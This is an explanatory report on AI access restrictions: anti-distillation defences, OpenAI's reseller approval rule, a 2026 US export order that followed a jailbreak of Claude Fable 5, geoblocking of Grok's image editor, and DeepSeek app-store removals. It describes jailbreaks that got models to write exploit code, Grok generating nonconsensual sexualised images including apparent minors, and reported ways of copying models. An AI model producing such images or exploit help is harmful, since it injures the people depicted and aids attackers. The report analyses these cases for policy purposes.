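These measures depend on what a request does, not where it comes from, so they shut out far fewer innocent people. They wrongly refuse fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, while a country block refuses every legitimate request it recognises as coming from China. Some lawful developers have still had to change their software to fit the new limits, and since 24 September developers have had to pay for requests the classifier blocks by mistake. The classifier also detects only one kind of misuse, so it would not stop a weapons engineer from using Claude for ordinary programming.

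The 90% to 99% reduction covers only the copying that Anthropic can detect, so a method it has never noticed would be missing from both the earlier and later totals. TMTPost reports that within four hours of Anthropic publishing its defences, a Chinese AI blogger remarked that the company had told ordinary users something about how to avoid a ban.

In internal tests that OpenAI published on 20 November, six AI models tried to extract reasoning from its systems. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI also closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, removing whole networks at once.

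Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that hiding the reasoning will be enough. They point out that developers usually test a defence on a model that has just finished copying, whereas a real copier would train it further by trial and error. After such training, models that had learned from easily available output improved as much as models that had learned from the full hidden reasoning. If this holds for the newest systems, the 8.6-point gap in Anthropic's test may exaggerate how much summaries protect. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that examine large batches of requests together could work better, but relays make those harder by mixing each customer's requests with other people's.

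### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI has also introduced a rule for resellers. On 21 October it announced that any service giving other people direct access to its models would need its review and approval from 20 November, when its new *Usage policies* (2026) took effect. The rule covers services like OpenRouter, known in the industry as model routers or AI gateways. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an app does not need approval just because it uses a model for its own features.

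An approved service must maintain safeguards that match OpenAI's and investigate suspected violations. If OpenAI bars a person from one service, the others must refuse that person too. OpenAI also forbids resellers from using its models' output to prepare training data for a competitor.

A reseller whose users share one key can attach a code called a SafetyID to each user's requests. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who that person is, and could block one abuser without cutting off the other users. This depends on the reseller assigning the codes honestly, since a dishonest one could give someone copying the model a thousand different codes.

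OpenRouter should have little trouble getting approval. Approval is much harder for b.ai, because it promises anonymous login and payment, which make it difficult to recognise customers whom OpenAI has barred elsewhere. Huxiu expects b.ai to change its business substantially or give up GPT. Smaller honest resellers may also suffer, since a review that takes a large company a few weeks of staff time could be too much work for two people with a useful tool.

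The most harmful sellers won't apply for permission. Shops that resell stolen accounts have never had it, and OpenAI must still find and close their accounts one network at a time. The rule helps a little by removing the excuse that a large, unexplained flow of requests comes from an ordinary reseller.

Huxiu speculates that OpenAI chose approval over a ban because relays reach customers it can't serve, who could otherwise easily switch to another model on the same site. That explanation fits poorly with OpenAI's list of supported countries, which excludes China and which OpenAI already expects API customers to enforce. An approved reseller that followed the list would have to turn away users in China, so a relay whose customers are mostly there has little reason to seek approval.

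## The US order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 based on users' nationality as well as their location. Foreign nationals needed a government licence to use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

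### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was open to the public, and its safeguards included classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available.

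A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. According to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026), a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls. A second jailbreak seems to have mattered more to the government's decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

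Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to comply, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. The company disabled both models that evening and left its older ones running.

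### How long the models were unavailable

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement in two stages. On 26 June he eased it for Mythos 5 only, exempting more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

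News reports give different lengths for the outage. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts two weeks, while S&P Global (2026) reports roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, puts the suspension at about three weeks. The dates give these figures:

| Period | Dates | Length |
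|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on sale before the order | 9 to 12 June | 3 days |
| Licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the approved US institutions | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
| Licence requirement on Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5 switched off | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, more than six times as long as it had been available. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

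### When access counts as an export

An export control requires a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American system for civilian technology. Its rules also cover some transfers within the United States. If a firm in Texas shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. This is called a deemed export.

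Anthropic described the order as covering "foreign nationals", but the legal term is "foreign person", which excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. A Brazilian engineer with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5 without a licence, while a Brazilian colleague on a temporary work visa could not. The order also required a licence for exports to any destination, which, taken literally, covered an American citizen using the model in Paris.

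BIS usually controls a technology by adding it to a published list. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

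The letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

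The harder legal problem is what Anthropic exports when a foreigner types a question. The clearest of Rozenshtein's three answers is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff. A second answer is the model's output, since a reply that helps someone develop controlled hacking software might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking some replies but not all use.

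The June letter went further and treated access itself as the export. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if Commerce already had that power.

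Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has not "released" the model to a user who receives a reply, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary software's object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison may understate the risk, because Anthropic has reported copying of its models through millions of exchanges. But distillation is possible with any model that answers questions, so Commerce's argument would make every chatbot a controlled export.

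Whether the order was lawful remains unsettled. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the notice and consultation steps that the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later.

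### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The signals it normally uses to locate users, such as IP addresses and phone numbers, don't show citizenship. Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents in April, but even a passport would not be enough, because it does not show whether a foreign citizen has a green card. An American driving licence does not prove citizenship.

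To apply the rule exactly, Anthropic would have needed citizenship or immigration papers from everyone who wanted to keep using the models. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

Business customers were even harder to sort by nationality. If an American hospital's software sends doctors' notes to Fable 5 for summarising, Anthropic sees the hospital's account but not which doctor wrote each note, and some of the doctors may be on temporary visas. Only the hospital could separate them, and it would have to change its software to do so. Greenberg Traurig points out that the same difficulty affects automated agents and any internal tool that passes work to the model.

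Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few well-known American customers connected, though probably not within 90 minutes. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since every American who lost access had a reason to object to the order. But the technical obstacles were real, and a company facing criminal penalties would probably have made the same choice without any political motive.

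The arrangement of 26 June avoided the problem by dropping nationality as the test. Commerce approved a list of institutions and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 too. A provider can enforce a list of 100 organisations because it knows who its large customers are.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The government's fullest account came a day later from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to get past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant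 last step and said the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It said US officials worried that Anthropic had given the model to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

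Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such flaws would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

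Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. These tests support Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak had produced, but they don't show what it might have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5's advantage over older models would be larger.

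Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter signed by about 100 cybersecurity professionals, who said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that defenders need this behaviour from a model when they repair their own software, and that blocking it would only weaken the model for defence. Kahn notes that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, chaining several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help.

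Politics complicates any judgement of the government's motives. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Commerce has not published that assessment, so his account is hard to check.

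### What Anthropic agreed to

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

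Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

According to the 30 June letter, which Sobhan describes from a copy seen by Reuters, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

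In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. It would probably score high on ease of discovery, since Moussouris described it as simple.

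### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026) but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (DW).

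OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved the release, saying "no such permission is required or granted". President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary system, in which companies can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined a request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

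The request sorted users by organisation, which made it easy to apply. It came before launch, so no customer lost a tool already in use. But it still shut out almost everyone, including people in countries that OpenAI normally serves.

### Whom a nationality rule would have stopped

The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Anthropic already refused users in all three, so the order mainly shut out foreigners whom Anthropic had accepted, such as Canadians, Germans and Indian engineers working in California. Some people in blocked countries had been reaching Claude through VPNs and relay services, and they lost Fable 5 too because Anthropic shut the model down completely. A rule applied only to known foreigners would have missed anyone using an account that looked American.

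The jailbreak worked the same way for users in Ohio and Shanghai. Even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order perfectly, American criminals and foreign agents using stolen American accounts would still have had access to a model with an unrepaired flaw. The new classifier checks the content of each request, whoever sends it. When it wrongly flags a legitimate request, the user gets a weaker answer, whereas the shutdown took away the whole model.

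There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, though an attacker would have had only three days to use one. Anyone who wanted to repeat Amazon's results during the outage could have used another model. Defenders could switch too, so for simple repairs the order probably made little difference to either side. It mattered more for difficult work, where Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were clearly better, and vetted defenders lost access to them along with possible attackers.

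The Washington think tank CEPA argues that the order harmed cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Their countries had been on every provider's list of supported countries, and they got no warning of the order. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, but it was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, American and foreign. The next day it reported that it had restored access to both models.

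## Grok and DeepSeek: blocking one feature or one app in one country

The June order took a whole model away from everyone because Anthropic had no way to apply it more narrowly. But a country limit can be much smaller than a country block. A provider can switch off one feature in a country and leave the rest of the service open, or an app store can stop offering one app there. In January 2026, X, Elon Musk's social network, announced a limit on one feature of its chatbot, Grok. A year earlier, the app of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had disappeared from app stores in Italy and South Korea.

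### Grok's image editor

Grok belongs to Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available in its own app, on its website and inside X. At the end of December 2025, X let users edit any picture posted there with Grok, and many used it to undress the women in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

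X first responded, around 9 January, by limiting image generation to paying users. According to TechSpot, this only stopped free users from requesting images from the Grok account in public replies, and they could still edit pictures on the desktop site and in the app.

### Three national blocks

The governments of Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*), and the Philippine government soon followed. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, explains that the three moved faster than richer countries because they had already blocked sites for pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the legal powers and technical means ready.

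| Country | Block | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | Announced 15 January | By the weekend of 24 January |

ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) lists Indonesia among the countries that had restored access by 26 January, but the Indonesian ministry did not announce the restoration until the following Sunday.

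All three governments relied on promises when they lifted their blocks. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator met X's representatives once, on 21 January, and reopened access two days later on the basis of "initial assurances". Indonesia was stricter. X sent the Indonesian minister a letter listing new technical protections and restrictions on some features, and VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that the ministry intended to test them continuously and block Grok again if they failed. Neither government published anything as specific as the nine conditions Italy had set for ChatGPT in 2023.

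It's hard to tell how much the blocks achieved, because X was also under investigation in Britain and California when it announced its main restrictions on 14 January. The blocks shut out everyone in the three countries who used Grok to write or look things up. They also gave little protection to the people in the pictures, because a user in another country could still use Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph. The Malaysian regulator had received only 17 complaints about Grok, but that is probably a poor measure of the number of victims, since many would never have seen the images.

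### How X limited one feature by country

X announced that the Grok account on X would stop editing pictures of real people into bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in all countries. X would also geoblock the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW. xAI was preparing a similar limit for the separate Grok app. The statement didn't list the jurisdictions, although TechSpot reports that the United Kingdom was one.

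To apply a limit like this, the service must first recognise that a request is of the forbidden kind, here a revealing picture of a real person, and then look up the user's country to decide whether to refuse. If it fails to recognise the request, it lets the image through even when it identifies the country correctly. A user in London can still use the rest of Grok, but the limit also shuts out people with a harmless reason to make such pictures, such as a swimwear shop with a consenting model or someone editing a holiday photo of herself.

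X may have replaced the country limit with a global rule within a week. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes a letter of 6 March in which lawyers for X and xAI wrote that strict safeguards against images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least 20 January.

### What testers could still make

Journalists tried the tool as soon as X announced the changes. On 15 January the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could also generate pictures of people in bikinis. The California result is ambiguous, because X had promised to block these images only where they were illegal and hadn't said whether that included California. The Guardian's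 test a day later is clearer evidence of failure. Its reporters turned photographs of fully clothed real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis and posted the videos on X without any sign of moderation.

The largest test came from nine Reuters reporters, who gave Grok prompts written to resemble real abuse. They often told Grok that the person in the photo had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. By then, Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X had therefore made the abuse less visible, but people could still make the pictures in private.

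Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same Reuters prompts, but a person who lost access to Grok might still have found another tool. The prompts gave the models an obvious reason to refuse, which a real abuser would leave out. NPR (2026) cites a December Wired report that Google's and OpenAI's image tools could also put people in bikinis.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, tested the supposedly global safeguards on 9 March, three days after the lawyers' letter. It uploaded a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without requiring confirmation that he had agreed. The Amsterdam judge also noted that the company had described safeguards for Grok on X and on its website, but apparently none for the standalone app.

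Better geolocation would not have prevented most of these failures, because either Grok failed to detect forbidden requests or X left one access route unrestricted.

### When the victim lives somewhere else

Even a perfect country limit on who can make such images would not protect people whose photos are uploaded from another country. Suppose a man in a country where the images are legal uploads a photo of a former colleague in Amsterdam. X makes the picture because his internet address is in a permitted country. He posts it, and her friends in other countries see it. Her country's law had no effect because X never checked where she lived.

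Three rules from the Grok affair each use a different person's location:

| Rule | Whose location matters | What the provider can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's country limit | The person making the image | The user's IP address | Victims in countries that forbid the image, if the user is elsewhere |
| UK Online Safety Act | The person seeing the image | The viewer's IP address | Viewers abroad, including people the victim knows |
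| Amsterdam court order | The person in the image | Nothing reliable, since a photo rarely shows where someone lives | Victims who live outside the Netherlands |

Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the Act, says the British rule "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see". X could therefore comply with this part of the law by hiding an image from British viewers and leaving it up for everyone else. That works reasonably well for keeping pornography away from British children, but badly for a woman in Leeds who appears in the image, because her employer in Dublin could still see it.

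On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court banned X and xAI from generating and distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as Grok violates that ban. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

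Commentators disagree about how far the order extends. Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live and so can avoid undressing Dutch residents only by refusing to undress anyone. DutchNews.nl (2026) reads the order as covering only images spread in the Netherlands of people who live there. Even on that reading, X would have difficulty complying through country-level blocking. Blocking Dutch users would leave foreign users free to make the images, and hiding posts from Dutch viewers would not satisfy the ban on generating them. A consent check would comply but would be hard to do reliably.

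The main objection to a worldwide effect is that it lets one country's court decide what people elsewhere may do. If a Dutch judge can do this for deepfakes, a government that bans satire of its president could claim the same power. The objection is weaker for fake nudes because laws against them are widespread. In the United States, for example, a 2025 federal law made it a crime to publish them without consent. Laws differ more over bikini pictures, which the American law generally doesn't cover because it concerns nudity and sexual conduct. A country limit makes some sense for a picture that is lawful in one place and unlawful in another. But a fake nude harms the real person it depicts wherever the user is, so a rule based on consent fits better.

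### Investigations and lawsuits since the blocks

The three Asian governments did not have to prove their cases in court before acting. Regulators elsewhere have moved more slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X on 26 January. The European Parliament voted for an EU-wide ban on AI undressing services on the day of the Amsterdam ruling, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*.

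Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January. Three weeks later it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, so it applies more easily to images posted on X than to images made privately in the Grok app. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed it as open. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site in Britain.

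*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made images still on the Grok platform. In July, xAI sued to stop a Minnesota law against apps and websites that make nonconsensual sexual images, according to *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (National Memo, 2026). If other states pass similar laws, companies may have to choose between setting limits state by state, which IP address lookups would enforce poorly, and applying one rule nationwide.

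In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, the January limits came late, after Grok's maker had chosen to leave out protections that its rivals had.

### How an app store limits an app to certain countries

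Apple's and Google's app stores mainly use the country set on a customer's account, rather than the phone's location, to decide what to offer. Apple runs a separate version of its store for each of about 175 countries and regions. Developers choose where to offer an app, and Apple can remove it from one country's store without affecting the others. Customers can change their account's country, but Apple normally asks for a payment method from the new country, and Google allows only one change a year.

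Removing an app from the Italian store therefore affects an Italian student in Seoul who kept her Italian account, but not a Korean tourist in Rome. Stores can also check a user's location. When an American law forced TikTok out of US stores in January 2025, Apple also stopped visitors to the United States from downloading or updating it.

Governments like to act through app stores because Apple and Google have local offices and a lot of business to lose, while the developer may have neither. China did so in 2023. In early August, two weeks before new Chinese rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store. It told developers that their apps contained content illegal in China and that such services needed a licence. Many of the apps were small programs that passed customers' questions to OpenAI's models, so the removals closed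 a route to those models that OpenAI's light enforcement had left open.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on 27 January 2025, a week after the company released its R1 model. The company said in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Regulators in Europe and Asia quickly asked what data it collected and on what legal basis.

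**Italy.** The Garante, which had stopped ChatGPT in 2023, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, before the Garante had issued any order, and the head of the Garante said he didn't know whether the questions were the reason. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

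OpenAI had negotiated its return to Italy within a month, but DeepSeek did not, and the Garante's order stayed in place through 2025. Italians still used the service. In June 2025 the country's competition authority opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case around the end of the year, after the company promised better warnings. Italians would not have needed those warnings if the January order had kept them from using DeepSeek.

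South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, with DeepSeek's agreement. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included the text of people's prompts, which went to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April, after 72 days.

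DeepSeek had lost most of its daily users in South Korea before the app stores removed it. Mobile Index, a Korean app-tracking service, counted about 190,000 daily users on 28 January and about 75,000 on 4 February, a fall of roughly 60%. The removal came eleven days later. Curiosity had faded, and several ministries and companies had barred the app from their computers. Comparing January with March would therefore attribute to the removal a decline that had mostly happened before it.

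**Germany.** In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or meet the European rules on sending data abroad. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to review such reports promptly but leaves the decision to them. Neither company announced a removal in the months that followed. Google's store alone showed more than 50 million downloads of the app worldwide.

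Some governments chose a narrower measure. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices but left the public free to use it. This protects official information from the same risk and shuts out almost no one else.

### What removal leaves open

Removing an app from a store mostly stops new users. South Korea's regulator acknowledged that DeepSeek's website and installed copies of its app still worked, and advised people not to enter personal information. Existing users could therefore still send the same data to the same servers. They could also be less safe, because an app removed from the store may stop receiving security updates. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, but they risk downloading a fake.

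DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so people can run the models without its app. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds by the end of January 2025. A company in Milan could use the model that way without sending anything to DeepSeek.

This is a good result for a privacy regulator, whose objection was to where the data went, because people who switch to a copy on their own computer keep their data there. It doesn't help a government that worries about the model itself, for example because the model repeats Chinese censorship or refuses too few dangerous requests, since app stores can't remove a model that people have already downloaded.

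## Websites that block whole countries against fraud and bots

South Korea's regulator had DeepSeek's app removed to protect Koreans who might use it. But website operators such as shops, banks and volunteer software projects block a country because they expect to lose more than they gain from its visitors.

### Why a block can pay

The figures in this example are invented. An American kitchenware shop receives 50 orders a year from one country. Forty are genuine and earn the shop $20 each, or $800 in total. The other ten use stolen cards. When the cards' owners dispute the charges, the shop loses the goods, the postage and a fee, which comes to about $150 an order, or $1,500 in total. Blocking the country therefore saves the shop $700 a year, even though four out of five orders from there are genuine. With these figures, blocking saves money whenever more than about 12% of orders are fraudulent,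 because one fraudulent order cancels the profit on seven or eight genuine ones.

The shop could check orders instead. Suppose a screening service charges $500 a year plus $5 an order and catches eight of the ten frauds. The shop would earn $800, pay $750 for screening and lose $300 to the remaining fraud, leaving it $250 worse off than with a block. If the country sent ten times as many orders with the same share of fraud, the shop would make a profit of $2,000 with screening. So if two countries have the same fraud rate, the shop might block only the one with fewer customers.

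The saving also depends on how many fraudsters evade the block. If five of the ten come back through an address in another country, the block prevents only $750 of fraud and still costs $800 in lost profit. The shop may never notice, because the fraud now shows up under a different country. An honest customer has less reason to disguise their location and will probably buy a saucepan elsewhere.

The trade-off is more lopsided for a bank. A Canadian bank that serves only Canadians expects few genuine logins from Pakistan, and a single successful theft can cost it thousands of dollars. Blocking the country mostly shuts out the bank's own customers who are travelling or visiting family, and they may badly need their money.

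Visitors from some countries also cost more to serve. In 2018 Fastly, which delivers web pages for other sites, charged more than twice as much for traffic in South Africa as in North America. A site that sells nothing in South Africa saves a little money by blocking all visitors from there, including honest ones.

### What site owners said

*Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* describes posts found on forums where site owners trade advice. One shop owner complained of orders placed with stolen cards and asked how to block African traffic. Some of the orders were addressed to the cardholders' own homes in the United States, so refusing to ship to Africa would not have stopped them. Another owner had bought a yearly service that blocked a list of countries and had not received a Nigerian order since. A third couldn't imagine why anyone in Nigeria would need to see the site. Some owners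 sent blocked visitors to a page that falsely said the site was down.

Jenna Burrell's earlier study of internet use in Ghana found similar attitudes on one such forum. Site owners on the forum saw Africa as a source of abuse with no legitimate users, and often advised one another to block the whole continent over abuse from one part of it. Part of the conflict came from a misunderstanding, as dating sites blocked Ghanaians for asking possible partners for money or gifts, which is socially acceptable in Ghana. One of those sites later said that it blocked all traffic from Africa.

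Companies occasionally explained the blocking when customers complained on social media. President's Choice Financial, a Canadian bank, cited security measures. The department store Macy's said people could view its site only from places it delivered to. It did not answer a customer who pointed out that she wanted her order sent to an American address.

These posts show that fear of fraud leads some site owners to block countries. They can't show how many do, since people who ask on a forum how to block Nigeria are not typical owners.

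### What the 2018 studies measured

*Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* tested 7,081 websites in May 2018 from 16 connections in nine countries. The researchers compared the United States with Pakistan and with a group of three African countries: Botswana, Kenya and South Africa. They used a strict filter:

1. They kept a site only if it loaded every time from the United States, never loaded from the other region, and always failed there in the same way.
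2. They opened each remaining site by hand, to rule out faults in their software.
3. They traced how far each request travelled, to check that the refusal came from the site's own server and not from a censor on the way.

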